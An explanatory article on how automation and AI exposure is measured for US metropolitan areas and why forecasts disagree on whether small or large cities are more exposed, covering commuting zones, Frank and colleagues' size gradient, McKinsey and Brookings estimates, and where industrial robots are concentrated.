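# Automation exposure across US metropolitan areas and how it varies with city size

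## How exposure is measured for a metropolitan area

Automation exposure is the degree to which a technology could do the work people in a place now do. The technology might be an industrial robot, a payroll program or a large language model (an AI system that reads and writes text). Researchers calculate exposure for cities as well as for occupations because the mix of jobs differs considerably from city to city.

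Much of the US research asks whether small or large cities are more exposed to automation. Frank, Sun and colleagues (2018) concluded that small cities are, in *Small cities face greater impact from automation*. *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ*, a 2025 analysis from the think tank Brookings, found nearly the reverse for generative AI (AI that produces text, code or images), with San Jose, San Francisco and New York among the most exposed metros. The two findings are compatible because both studies use the same short calculation but differ most in the score they give each occupation.

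### Where a city begins and ends

The federal Office of Management and Budget groups counties into metropolitan statistical areas, or metros. According to the Census Bureau, the current rules require a metro to have an urban area of at least 50,000 people and include outlying counties with strong commuting ties to the center. The US has had 387 metros since July 2023. In most of this research, "city" means the whole metro, not just the municipality inside it. Boundaries change with commuting patterns, so a metro may contain different counties in 2023 than it did in 2000.

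A combined statistical area is a larger unit, which the Census Bureau's *Guidance for Metropolitan and Micropolitan Statistical Area Data Users* describes as a group of adjacent metropolitan or micropolitan areas. A micropolitan area is the equivalent of a metro around a town of 10,000 to 50,000 people. Frank and colleagues count both combined areas and metros as cities, but say they count a metro by itself only if it isn't part of a combined area. San Jose and San Francisco are in the same combined area but are separate metros in the Brookings figures.

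Economists who study robots and trade mostly prefer the commuting zone, a group of counties within which most people both live and work. The Department of Agriculture devised these zones in the 1980s to study rural labor markets, which metropolitan areas leave out. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Commuting Zones and Labor Market Areas* puts 61% of counties outside every metropolitan and micropolitan area. Commuting zones cover the whole country, and the 1990 version has 722 in the continental US.

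A clustering procedure draws the zones. For each pair of counties, it adds the commuters in both directions and divides by the smaller county's resident workforce. If 2,000 people commute from a county of 10,000 workers to a larger neighbor and 500 commute the other way, the link is 2,500 / 10,000, or 25%. The procedure joins the most closely linked counties first, then keeps merging groups until the average link between them falls below a cutoff. In the preliminary 2020 version, two groups can merge with an average link of only 2.3%, a threshold that the USDA Economic Research Service concedes has no firm justification. That version has 592 zones, compared with 741 in 1990, and one of them joins San Diego to three counties near Lake Tahoe, about nine hours away by car.

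The way commuting zones are drawn can change the results of a study that uses them. Foote, Kutzbach and Vilhuber (2017), in *Recalculating*, tested this on a well-known estimate of how Chinese imports affected US manufacturing employment in the 1990s. When they redrew the zones with nearly the original method, the estimate shrank by a quarter, from about -0.87 to -0.66, but was still clearly different from zero. They also redrew the zones 1,000 times, each time adding random error of a plausible size to the commuting counts. On average, more than 5% of the US population ended up in a different zone. The best-known robot studies also combine industry-wide changes with each area's mix of industries, so their estimates may depend on how the zones are drawn too.

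The choice of geographic unit also determines which places count as small in comparisons by city size. Even the smallest metro has a town of 50,000 people, while a small commuting zone may have no sizable town. Merging metros into combined areas removes some modest-sized places from the small group and makes the large areas larger. If those places are prosperous satellites full of professionals, removing them would make the remaining small cities look more exposed to older kinds of automation. Averages over large areas also hide variation. Within California, the Brookings county figures for generative AI exposure range from 26.7% in Mono County to 42.8% in Santa Clara County. The Upjohn Institute's *New labor market definition centers on how job changes spill over* presents the work of economist Timothy Bartik, who considers the official areas too big or too poorly drawn for directing help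 to distressed places. He proposes boundaries based on how far the effects of job changes in one county spill into its neighbors.

A map of exposure that counts every county equally mostly reflects land area rather than the number of workers. In *How exposed is work to robotics?*, Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) found their most extreme county scores in small rural counties, where a single industry can dominate the result, so they drew a second map with dots representing workers. Similarly, a regression that counts each city once describes the typical city, which is not where most workers live.

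City size can be measured by population or by total employment, which Frank and colleagues use. This choice usually matters less than where the city's boundary is drawn. It changes the results only if the ratio of jobs to residents differs between small and large cities. If every city had one job for every two residents, for example, switching from residents to jobs would halve every city's size without changing how the cities compare.

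### From national scores to a local figure

Nearly all exposure figures for places come from one formula:

exposure of a city = Σ over occupations of (share of the city's workers in the occupation) × (national score of the occupation)

A metropolitan area's exposure is the average of its occupations' exposure scores, weighted by each occupation's share of local employment. The shares come from government employment surveys. The score may be the probability that machines will take over the occupation, or the fraction of its tasks that a language model could speed up. For example, Brookings took ratings from researchers at OpenAI, matched 738 of the 858 rated occupations to federal employment data, and multiplied each rating by the occupation's local employment.

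An area's exposure can be calculated from its employment by industry instead of by occupation. Sartor and colleagues first scored 774 occupations by how closely the abilities they require match the capabilities of robots. They then averaged those scores for each of 250 industries, using the industry's national mix of occupations, and weighted the industry scores by employment in each of 3,217 counties. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) uses the growth of robots in each industry instead of a score.

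Each occupation has the same exposure score everywhere, so a cashier in Tulsa scores the same as one in Boston, and two cities differ only because their mix of jobs differs. For example, suppose a small industrial city and a large office city have three kinds of job between them.

| Job group | Small city, share of jobs | Large city, share of jobs | Automation score | AI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
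| Production | 40% | 10% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Service | 40% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Professional | 20% | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |

With the automation scores, the small city's exposure is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.64, and the large city's is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.46. With the AI scores, the small city's exposure is 0.04 + 0.12 + 0.12 = 0.28, and the large city's is 0.01 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.43. The ranking reverses even though each city's mix of jobs is the same in both calculations.

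Both cities have the same share of service jobs, so service work doesn't contribute to the reversal. They differ only in 30% of their jobs, which are production jobs in the small city and professional jobs in the large one. The gap between the cities is therefore 0.3 times the difference between the production and professional scores, which is 0.3 × (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.18 for automation and 0.3 × (0.1 - 0.6) = -0.15 for AI. The small city will look more exposed to any technology that scores higher on production work than on professional work. Real scores can diverge just as sharply. Across 22 broad job families, Sartor and colleagues found that their robotics ranking is nearly the reverse of the AI ranking.

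The usual formula gives each occupation one national score, but the assumption that an occupation is the same everywhere is partly wrong. Atalay, Sotelo and Tannenbaum (2024), in *The Geography of Job Tasks*, analyzed the text of several million online job ads from 2012 to 2017. Ads in the most populous commuting zones mention analysis and dealing with people more often, and routine manual work less often, than ads in the least populous. Part of this reflects different occupations, but between 10% and 50% of the variation in tasks and technology between large and small zones lies within occupations. For routine manual tasks, 53% of the gap remained when they compared jobs in the same detailed occupation. Because national scores omit these differences within occupations, and machines have historically taken over routine manual work first, the usual formula probably understates how much more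 exposed small places are to that kind of automation. Job ads describe vacancies, though, and the work people end up doing may differ from the ad.

The scores are also the least certain input. IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* describes an experiment in which four AI models scored identical descriptions of occupations. The share of occupations with high direct exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, depending on the model. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most widely used ratings, which Brookings also uses, are dated because they describe what a language model could do in early 2023. A local figure reported to one decimal place is therefore still uncertain, even if the employment data are accurate.

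### Reading a size gradient

The size gradient is the change in exposure for each tenfold increase in city size. Researchers use tenfold steps because city sizes vary so widely that, on an ordinary axis, nearly every other city would cluster at the opposite end from New York. A logarithmic axis spreads cities out more evenly, since the distance from 100,000 jobs to 1 million is the same as from 1 million to 10 million.

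Frank and colleagues measure a city's exposure by its expected job impact, the average probability of automation across its jobs, in percent. They report a slope of about -3.2 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of jobs. A city with 1 million jobs should therefore have an expected job impact about 3.2 points lower than a city with 100,000, and a doubling in size should lower it by roughly one point. Expected job impact ranges from about 50% to 75% across their cities, so a 3.2-point difference is visible but not large.

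The slope gives the steepness of the line but not how closely cities follow it. Researchers measure that with the correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. Here it is -0.53. Its square, R-squared, is 0.28, so city size accounts for 28% of the variation in expected job impact between cities, and the other 72% is among cities of similar size. Many small cities will therefore be less exposed than many large ones. The result is highly statistically significant, but with some 380 cities that only rules out chance as an explanation and does not mean the relationship is tight.

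Saying that city size "accounts for" differences in exposure is a claim about prediction. When Frank and colleagues added measures such as income, education and the specialization of local jobs, the coefficient on city size changed sign from one model to the next, because large cities also have more specialized jobs. A gradient without these controls describes the actual differences between small and large cities, while adding them gives a more hypothetical comparison between cities that differ in size but match on every controlled measure.

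Slopes from different studies are comparable only if the exposure measures share a unit. Percentage points of automation probability do not convert into the standard deviations used by Sartor and colleagues, who advise treating their index as a ranking rather than an amount.

"Size effect" is ambiguous in this field. It can mean the influence of city size on exposure, which the size gradient measures, or the magnitude of automation's effect on jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate that one more robot per thousand workers lowered a commuting zone's employment-to-population ratio by 0.39 percentage points is a size effect in the second sense and involves no comparison of small and large cities. Either effect can occur without the other, so a technology with a steep size gradient may eliminate no jobs.

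### Exposure, adoption and effect

Exposure is what a technology could do, adoption is what employers have installed or workers use, and effect is the resulting change in employment or pay. These can differ widely. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic compared older ratings of which tasks language models could speed up with records of what people used its Claude models for. In computer and mathematical occupations, the ratings covered 94% of tasks and the recorded use covered 33%, though total AI use was presumably higher because the records cover only Anthropic's products. Unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations had not risen systematically since late 2022, but hiring of workers aged 22 to 25 into those occupations seemed to have slowed.

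Cost explains part of the gap between exposure and adoption. A robot that could do a job may still cost more than the worker, particularly where wages are low, and safety rules or difficult installation may prevent its use even when it costs less. Sartor and colleagues call their index an upper bound for this reason. Two cities with identical exposure could adopt automation at different speeds.

Even when employers adopt a technology, employment in the exposed occupation can rise or fall. Frank and colleagues give the example of the cash machine, which took over part of the bank teller's work but also made branches cheaper to open. The number of tellers in the US rose, and their work shifted toward advice and customer relationships. Brookings counts a job as exposed whether AI would replace the worker or make the worker more productive. Automation also affects people whose own jobs are not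 exposed, for example when laid-off factory workers spend less in local shops. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that forecasts of automatable jobs should not be read as forecasts of employment, because they leave out how other occupations and industries respond.

Finding an effect therefore requires comparing, over time, places or workers that differ in exposure but would otherwise have fared alike. The second condition is harder to meet. *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, a 2026 commentary from Equitable Growth, a Washington research organization, notes that most studies linking AI exposure to employment cannot separate the effects of AI from everything else happening in the economy. For example, a city with many software developers is highly exposed to AI and also unusually sensitive to a slump in technology hiring that has some other cause.

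## Forecasts of automation risk, in which small metros rank higher

The evidence that small cities are more exposed comes from forecasts published between 2013 and 2019. Two Oxford researchers estimated the probability that computers could do each occupation, and Frank and colleagues applied those estimates to local employment. In the Brookings report *Automation and Artificial Intelligence*, Muro, Maxim and Whiton (2019) did the same with estimates from the consulting firm McKinsey of how many of each occupation's tasks machines could do. In both studies, small cities were more exposed on average, but some very large metros were about as exposed as places a small fraction of their size.

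### Where the probabilities came from

In 2013 the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and the machine learning researcher Michael Osborne estimated the probability that computers could take over each of 702 US occupations. They started with a workshop where experts picked out occupations that were clearly automatable or clearly not. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that they labeled 70 occupations by hand, 37 of them as at risk.

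A classifier, a program that learns from labeled examples, then gave every occupation a probability based on nine ratings from O\*NET, a federal database of occupations' skills and working conditions. Frey and Osborne chose ratings for things computers were bad at: manual dexterity, finger dexterity, working in cramped spaces, originality, fine arts, social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and caring for others. Occupations that needed little of any of these generally got a high probability.

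Frey and Osborne concluded that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation over the next two decades. Nobody could check this, because there was no list of occupations that computers would take over. Their classifier reproduced the hand labels well (94% of the occupations it marked as at risk carried that label), but those labels were predictions too. *Opening the Frey/Osborne Black Box* (2016) worked backward from the probabilities to the tasks within each job and found a few probabilities that looked wrong, such as 96% for compensation and benefits managers.

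In a 2016 paper for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn estimated that only 9% of jobs were at high risk. As Acemoglu and Restrepo describe it, they argued that many workers specialize in the parts of their occupation that are hard to automate. For example, a bookkeeper who spends most of the day advising clients is at less risk than the job title suggests. Arntz and her co-authors started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities and re-estimated them using workers' descriptions of their own tasks, so the two sets of estimates are not independent.

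### The gradient across 380 cities

Frank and colleagues combined Frey and Osborne's probabilities with federal counts of workers in about 700 occupations in 2014, which cover 99.99% of national employment. They calculated each city's expected job impact, which is the average probability across all its jobs. It ranges from 50.8% in San Jose to 73.1% in Mayagüez, Puerto Rico. Every city is above Frey and Osborne's 47% because that figure is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 0.7, not an average. In a city with equal numbers of jobs at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, a third of the jobs would be above 0.7, while the expected job impact would be 60%.

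Kellogg Insight's *How Will Automation Affect Different U.S. Cities?* (2018) says that 68% of jobs in Las Vegas could be automated. The article is about a paper by Frank and colleagues, including Hyejin Youn, who taught at the Kellogg business school. In the paper, they are more cautious and warn that expected job impact may not correspond to any change in net employment.

The size gradient of about -3.2 points is based on Frey and Osborne's probabilities. With the estimates from Arntz and her co-authors, the gradient shrinks to -1.24, the correlation weakens from -0.53 to -0.26, and city size accounts for about 7% of the variation instead of 28%. Frank and colleagues also pooled workers from the 50 smallest cities and, separately, from the 50 largest. The average probability of automation was 0.65 in the small cities and 0.60 in the large ones.

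For two cities that differ a hundredfold in population, or two tenfold steps, the first gradient predicts a gap of 6.4 points and the second a gap of 2.5. Individual cities often don't fit these gradients. Cumberland, on the border of Maryland and West Virginia, has about 100,000 people, while Dallas-Fort Worth had nearly 7 million in 2014, so the first gradient implies that Dallas should be about 6 points less exposed. But in the full ranking that Frank and colleagues attached to their preprint, Cumberland has an expected job impact of 61.52%, Dallas-Fort Worth 61.55% and Duluth, Minnesota, 61.57%. They rank 104th, 105th and 106th from the least exposed.

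Many metros depart from the trend of lower exposure in larger cities. Las Vegas (67.8%) and Riverside, California (64.8%), are large metros with above-average exposure. The university towns of Ithaca, New York (55.6%), and Corvallis, Oregon (56.6%), are less exposed than New York City (57.6%). About two-thirds of the cities in the ranking fall between 60% and 66%, which suggests a standard deviation of about 3 points. If size accounts for 28% of the variance, a typical city is about 2.5 points away from the exposure predicted by its size. The trend predicts the same difference between two cities when one is six times as large as the other.

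The difference in risk between small and large cities is also slight compared with the amount of automation these forecasts imply in cities of every size. Frank and colleagues calculate that the expected number of affected workers grows with city size raised to the power 0.978, so a city ten times larger would have about 9.5 times as many affected workers. A national retraining program that allocated money by these figures would still spend most of it in large cities.

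The study probably did not really merge metros into combined areas, since the preprint ranks San Jose separately from San Francisco and Boulder separately from Denver, and the total of 380 is close to the number of ordinary metros in the country. Merging satellites such as Boulder into larger areas might have made the gradient steeper.

### Why large cities scored lower

Large cities divide work more finely, which could have made their jobs either easier or harder to automate. Narrow, repetitive jobs are easier to automate, as assembly lines show, but a narrow job may also require rare knowledge. In Youn's example in Kellogg Insight, the few people who run a small-town restaurant share the cooking, cleaning and bookkeeping, while a large city has restaurant companies big enough to employ a marketing team or a lawyer who specializes in the industry. In 2018, machines seemed far from doing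 that specialized work.

To see which jobs produce the gap, Frank and colleagues split it into a contribution from each occupation:

contribution = (occupation's probability - average probability in large cities) × (occupation's share of jobs in small cities - its share in large cities)

Suppose an occupation has a probability of 0.9 and makes up 4% of jobs in small cities and 3% in large ones. Its contribution is (0.9 - 0.6) × (0.04 - 0.03) = 0.003, which is 6% of the total gap of 0.05. An occupation with a probability below 0.6 adds to the gap if it is more common in large cities, because both factors are negative.

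Cashiers contribute the most to the gap between small and large cities because they have a high probability of automation and are a larger share of the workforce in small cities. Software developers also add to the gap because they have a low probability and are more common in large cities. Elementary school teachers reduce it because they also have a low probability but are relatively more common in small cities. Occupations with below-average probabilities account for more of the gap than those with above-average ones. The gap is therefore due more to small cities having a smaller share of professional and technical jobs than to their having many automatable jobs, which large cities also have.

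Frank and colleagues then grouped occupations into five clusters with similar skills and measured how employment in each cluster grows with city size:

number of workers ∝ (city size)^β

If the exponent β is 1, a cluster of occupations has the same share of jobs in cities of every size. If β is above 1, the cluster's share rises with city size. The exponent was highest for technical occupations such as mathematicians and chemists and lowest for entertainment and service jobs.

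| Cluster | Exponent (β) | Workers in a city ten times larger | Change in share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 1.39 | 24.5 times as many | +145% |
| Managerial | 1.08 | 12.0 times as many | +20% |
| Entertainment and service | 0.94 | 8.7 times as many | -13% |

Technical jobs are a small part of employment even in large cities, so such a steep exponent corresponds to a gradient of only a few points. The pattern doesn't hold for every technical occupation. In the preprint, Frank and colleagues report exponents of 1.30 for application software developers and 1.23 for lawyers, but only 0.75 for statisticians and 0.76 for actuaries. One possible reason is that many small cities have no recorded statisticians. If the fit leaves those cities out, it misses part of the difference between small and large cities.

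Their other explanation is specialization, which they measure with entropy. Entropy is high when a city's workers are evenly distributed across occupations and low when they are concentrated in a few:

H = -Σ p(j) × log p(j) / log N

Here p(j) is the share of workers in occupation j, and N is the number of occupations in the city. Dividing by log N puts every city on a scale from 0 to 1. Without this step, large cities would tend to look more diverse just because they have more occupations. With two occupations, an even split gives 1 and a split of 90% to 10% gives 0.47.

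Large cities have more occupations, but workers are spread less evenly among them, so their entropy is lower. Their entropy is also lower when Frank and colleagues calculate it from skills instead of job titles. They add that specialization alone does not protect a city. Detroit specialized in making cars and declined, while the San Francisco Bay Area specialized in information technology and prospered.

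The study tested these explanations with eight regressions. City size, income, education, output per person and the number of occupations together account for 53% of the variation in expected job impact. Adding the entropy of skills raises that to 60%, and adding all the specialization measures raises it to 66%. The study also fitted the models on a random half of the cities and predicted the other half, and the full model still did better, by about 10 percentage points on average. The coefficient on city size changes sign in these models.

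Much of the relationship behind the 66% is built into the data. Frank and colleagues calculate both expected job impact and entropy from the same local shares of employment. The skills data come from O\*NET, which also supplied the nine ratings behind Frey and Osborne's probabilities. In the preprint, a city's share of routine manual work has a correlation of 0.83 with its expected job impact, which is close to what one would expect because the probabilities already treat routine work as automatable. The regressions describe the occupational mix of exposed cities well, but they aren't independent evidence that specialization protects a city, and Frank and colleagues say the regressions don't establish cause.

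### The same pattern in automatable tasks

Muro and colleagues used a different measure, McKinsey's estimates of the share of current tasks that existing technology could take over in each of more than 800 occupations. The share is 87% for payroll clerks, 47% for retail salespeople, 29% for registered nurses and 8% for application software developers. The US average, weighted by 2016 employment, is 46%.

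In metros with fewer than 250,000 people, machines could do 48% of the tasks in the average worker's job, compared with 50% in rural areas. The share reaches 55% in small industrial metros like Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina, according to the report's summary, but its appendix lists 54.7% for Kokomo and 52.6% for Hickory. The highest share is 56.0%, in Dalton, Georgia. The share is much lower in university towns and state capitals, such as Charlottesville, Virginia (43.4%), and Bismarck, North Dakota (43.6%).

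The ten most populous metros range from 39.8% in Washington to 46.5% in Dallas-Fort Worth. Their simple average is 44.3%, nearly 4 points below the average for small metros. These figures and expected job impact are in different units, but their rankings can be compared.

| Metro | Frank and colleagues: expected job impact, 2014 | Muro and colleagues: automatable tasks, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Washington | 51.9% | 39.8% |
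| New York | 57.6% | 42.2% |
| Chicago | 59.7% | 45.3% |
| Los Angeles | 60.7% | 45.6% |
| Dallas-Fort Worth | 61.6% | 46.5% |
| Cumberland, MD-WV | 61.5% | 46.7% |
| Duluth, MN-WI | 61.6% | 45.5% |
| Ithaca, NY | 55.6% | 44.4% |
| Kokomo, IN | 66.9% | 54.7% |
| Napa, CA | 68.9% | 46.9% |
| Myrtle Beach, SC | 70.8% | 48.4% |

Cumberland, Dallas and Duluth are close together in both columns, so their near tie doesn't depend on using Frey and Osborne's probabilities. Among the cities that Frank and colleagues rank, Myrtle Beach drops from second most exposed to 93rd when McKinsey's scores are used, and Napa drops from 12th to 193rd. Both depend on tourism, and McKinsey considered some common jobs in tourist towns hard to automate, including hotel housekeeping at 18%. A city's rank can therefore depend heavily on how a forecaster scored one or two large occupations.

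Industry mix explains much of the variation in automation risk that city size does not. Muro and colleagues put the automatable share of tasks at 73% in hotels and restaurants, 59% in manufacturing, 34% in professional and technical services, and 27% in education. Moving a tenth of a city's jobs from professional services to manufacturing would raise its average by about 2.5 percentage points, or two-thirds of the gap between small metros and the ten largest. The averages for Kokomo and Ithaca, both small metros, differ by 10 points.

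Education also matters, and Muro and colleagues call it decisive among the 100 largest metros. In Washington, half of adults have a bachelor's degree, and 18% of jobs are in occupations where machines could do at least 70% of the tasks. In Stockton, California, the shares are 17% and 29%. Part of this difference follows from the scores, which average 24% for occupations that require a degree and 55% for the rest. Because large metros tend to have a higher share of graduates, education accounts for some of the apparent effect of size.

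Metros with fewer graduates are not always more exposed. In McAllen, Texas, only 18% of adults have a degree, compared with 43% in Austin, yet both metros have an average exposure of 44.3%. This is probably because McAllen has many home health aides, whose low-paid work requires no degree and scores just 11%, which lowers the metro's average about as much as software work lowers Austin's.

### An empirical law

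Frank and colleagues describe their result as the "first empirical law" connecting urbanization with the effect of automation on employment. They have some grounds for this, because the gradient has the same direction with Frey and Osborne's probabilities, the estimates from Arntz and her co-authors, and McKinsey's scores. When they removed occupations at random, the gradient did not reverse in any trial until they had removed half of them.

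A law should also hold for other years and other technologies, but the evidence for that is weaker. Frank and colleagues report two gradients, both from the same year, and one is less than half as steep as the other. The history in the Brookings report is a bigger problem for such a law. Muro and colleagues calculated the share of workers who were in routine occupations in 1980, before personal computers spread. These were the kind of occupations that computers and factory machines later took over. Detroit and Greensboro, both manufacturing centers, had shares of nearly 38%. But New York, San Francisco and Washington also ranked high, because they employed so many clerks and typists, while the smaller Las Vegas and Raleigh ranked low.

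Later job changes fit those figures. Between 1980 and 2016, many workers without a college education in the places with the most routine work moved into low-paid services. The share of these workers in such jobs rose by more than 12 percentage points in New York, San Francisco and Washington, compared with about 4 in Las Vegas and Raleigh. Offshoring and imports also contributed to the loss of routine jobs, and a handful of cities is too few to establish a gradient for 1980. Still, the same calculation made in 1980, with a score for office computing, might well have shown a higher risk in large cities.

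The gradient seems to reflect the US occupational mix in the mid-2010s and the technology that forecasters then expected. It appeared with several sets of scores, but the data don't support calling it a "law", which implies that it is permanent.

### Large errors and shared errors

Acemoglu and Restrepo make the more basic objection that such forecasts leave out how the rest of the economy responds. For example, the threat of automation may lower wages, or higher productivity may create new jobs in the same firm.

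Frank and colleagues concede much of this. They recommend skepticism about the absolute level of risk and defend only the comparison between cities. They say the gradient would disappear only if the probabilities had errors of "over 50%." This is a good answer to doubts about the probabilities' accuracy, but it does little to address Acemoglu and Restrepo's objection, which would stand even if every probability were exactly right. The ranking of cities would survive that objection only if the economy responded in much the same way in small and large places, and it may not. Low wages in small cities could slow automation there, which would narrow the gap between small and large cities. The new jobs that automation creates could also go mainly to large cities, which would widen it.

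The claim about errors is also narrower than it sounds. In the test described in the preprint's supplement, Frank and colleagues added a random number to each occupation's probability of automation, recalculated every city's exposure, and repeated this 500 times for each level of error. At the highest level, the random number ranged from -0.5 to 0.5, so the average size of the error was 0.25. The correlation with city size weakened but stayed clearly negative.

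The weakness of this test is that it draws each occupation's error separately, and separate errors mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of occupations. The test does not measure the effect of errors that many similar occupations share, which do not cancel.

To see how much this matters, suppose the employment shares of 100 occupations each differ by 0.2 percentage points between small and large cities. Fifty of the occupations are less skilled and more common in small cities, and the other fifty are highly skilled and more common in large ones. Suppose also that all 100 probabilities are wrong by 0.25.

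- If the direction of each error is random, the gap between small and large cities typically changes by 0.25 × 0.2 × √100 = 0.5 points.
- If the probabilities are too low for all the skilled occupations and too high for all the others, the gap changes by 0.25 × 0.2 × 100 = 5 points.

The errors are equally large in both cases, but in the second they would eliminate the 5-point difference that Frank and colleagues found between the 50 smallest and 50 largest cities. Removing occupations at random has the same limitation, because it barely changes the balance between skilled and unskilled work.

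Frey and Osborne's method is likely to produce errors shared by many occupations. Their nine ratings include originality, persuasion and negotiation, which professional work commonly requires. If computers became good at producing original text or persuasive arguments, the probabilities for many professional occupations would all be too low. Other probabilities may be too high, such as the 96% for compensation and benefits managers, which looks suspiciously high. These managers are more common in the less exposed cities, so lowering their probability would widen the gap, but only slightly because there are so few of them.

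*The Future of Employment Revisited* (2021) repeated Frey and Osborne's workshop exercise with research and industry experts in Austria, who also expected more change in routine clerical work than in complex professional work. Their agreement makes it less likely that the original workshop's judgments were unusual, but experts who share an expectation about technology can all be wrong in the same direction.

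### The forecasts as history

It is too soon to test either forecast against what employers have done, because Frey and Osborne's two decades end in the early 2030s and McKinsey expected full adoption no earlier than 2065. But both also include a judgment about which work machines would be able to do, and that judgment quickly became outdated.

Youn saw this possibility and told Kellogg Insight that if machines became "really generalized," it would be "a different story." Muro and colleagues also noted that AI might begin to put pressure on better-paid work, and described their estimates as an upper bound based on technology that already existed.

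Ten years after their original study, Frey and Osborne reconsidered it in *Generative AI and the Future of Work*. According to a summary from the Oxford Martin School, they concluded that generative AI had widened the scope of automation and would make many jobs easier for people with lower skills. They expected it to automate remote jobs more readily and to make communicating in person more valuable. They also thought that firms would mostly keep a person involved, because AI systems still produced false information. The point about remote jobs matters most for cities, because large metros have more office and professional work, which can be done remotely much more often than stocking shelves or running a production line.

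Software development was one of the occupations that made large cities look safe, and McKinsey thought machines could do only 8% of an application developer's tasks. The newer ratings that Anthropic used count tasks that a language model could speed up, not take over, and they include 94% of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations. Even so, estimates have risen for many skilled occupations, which is why scores made for AI tend to put large metros at the top.

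## Where industrial robots are used in the United States

US factories have used industrial robots for decades, but the Census Bureau did not ask them how many they had until its survey for 2018. Most published figures for metropolitan areas are estimates that divide a national total among places according to their industries.

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's trade association, defines an industrial robot as a reprogrammable machine that runs automatically and can do several tasks. Typical robots weld, paint, assemble, move or pack things. As Acemoglu and Restrepo point out, the definition excludes looms, elevators and cranes, which do only one job or need an operator. It also excludes software.

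### From a national count to a local estimate

The federation surveys robot suppliers every year and publishes the number of robots by country and industry, but not by city. Researchers estimate each city's number from its mix of industries. If US car makers have 100 robots per thousand workers, researchers assign 500 robots to a city with 5,000 car workers, regardless of how many its plants actually have.

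Acemoglu and Restrepo's measure, exposure to robots, works this way but estimates growth instead of the number in place. For each commuting zone, they calculate:

exposure to robots = Σ over industries of (industry's share of the zone's jobs in 1970) × (adjusted robot growth in the industry)

adjusted robot growth = (robots in 2007 - robots in 1993) / workers in 1990 - output growth × (robots in 1993 / workers in 1990)

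The last term subtracts the robots an industry would have added just by expanding. If an industry doubles both its output and its robots, it has not automated any further, and its adjusted growth is zero. The adjustment makes little difference because most industries had few robots in 1993. The simple increase in robots per worker accounts for 96% of the variation in adjusted growth between industries. Electronics is the exception, since it already had many robots and then grew quickly.

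The robot figures are averages for Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, not US figures. A US industry might buy robots because of its own troubles, such as union pressure for higher wages, which could also affect employment directly. Adoption in countries ahead of the US in adopting robots should mostly reflect better technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo left out Germany because it is so far ahead that its experience may be a poor guide to the US. They used employment shares from 1970 because robots could not yet have changed the local industrial mix.

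Suppose car makers had 5 robots per thousand workers in 1993 and 25 in 2007, while their output grew by 40%. Their adjusted growth is (25 - 5) - 0.4 × 5 = 18. Furniture makers went from 0.5 to 1.5 while their output grew by 20%, so their adjusted growth is (1.5 - 0.5) - 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. One town has 20% of its jobs in cars and 5% in furniture. Another has 2% in cars and 20% in furniture. All other workers in both towns are in industries without robots.

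- Car town: 0.20 × 18 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 3.6 robots per thousand workers
- Furniture town: 0.02 × 18 + 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.5 robots per thousand workers

Factories employ nearly the same share of people in both towns, but the car town's exposure is almost seven times as high. The calculation does not use the towns' populations.

### Which industries have the robots

In Acemoglu and Restrepo's data, the car industry had 38% of all industrial robots, electronics 15%, plastics and chemicals 10%, and metal products 7%. Robots were especially concentrated in the car industry in the US. Leigh, Lee and Kraft's *Disparities in Robot Adoption among U.S. Manufacturers* (2022) calculated from the federation's data that US car makers had 1,261 robots per 10,000 workers in 2016, while the rest of manufacturing had 101.

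The car industry bought 52% of the robots sold to US manufacturers in 2016, but its lead has since narrowed. In 2025 it installed 13,500 of about 38,000 robots, or 36%, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth*. The food industry installed about 3,000, which was 30% more than the year before and about as many as the metal and machinery industry or the electrical and electronics industry. The federation later raised the US total for 2025 to almost 38,500, second only to China's, in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026).

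In *U.S. Lags China in Factory Robot Deployment by 5 to 1 Ratio* (2025), the federation counted 393,700 robots at work in US factories. It puts US robot density at 307 per 10,000 manufacturing employees, the eighth highest in the world. This density is much higher than the metro figures because it leaves out workers outside manufacturing. Across the whole US workforce of roughly 160 million, there are about 2.5 factory robots per thousand workers.

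### The Brookings map

Brookings applied the same approach to metros in *Where the robots are* (2017), using the federation's figures for 2015. It assigned more than half of the country's 233,305 robots to ten Midwestern and Southern states, with 12% in Michigan. Detroit had more than three times as many as any other metro. *Cities Where Robots Are Taking Jobs* (Ausick, 2017) lists the five metros with the highest robot densities among the 100 largest.

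| Metro | Robots, 2015 | Robots per thousand workers | Workers implied by the two figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detroit | 15,115 | 8.5 | 1.8 million |
| Nashville | 3,922 | 4.8 | 820,000 |
| Louisville | 2,922 | 5.1 | 570,000 |
| Grand Rapids | 3,102 | 6.3 | 490,000 |
| Toledo | 2,374 | 9.0 | 260,000 |

Toledo has less than a sixth as many robots as Detroit but slightly more per worker. Some smaller metros have far higher densities than either. Kokomo, Indiana, which also ranked near the top for automatable tasks, has 35.2 robots per thousand workers, Elkhart, Indiana, has 25.9, and Morristown, Tennessee, has 16.6. In all, twelve smaller metros have higher densities than any of the 100 largest.

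Most small metros have few robots too, so density does not simply fall as cities get larger. Density is below two per thousand in 253 of the 382 metros, including at least 153 of the 282 outside the largest 100. It exceeds five in 35 of those 282 smaller metros, or 12%, and in only four of the 100 largest. Small metros vary more because a single plant can dominate local employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo's ten most exposed commuting zones also vary in size, and include both Detroit and the rural northern Michigan zones of Alpena and Houghton Lake.

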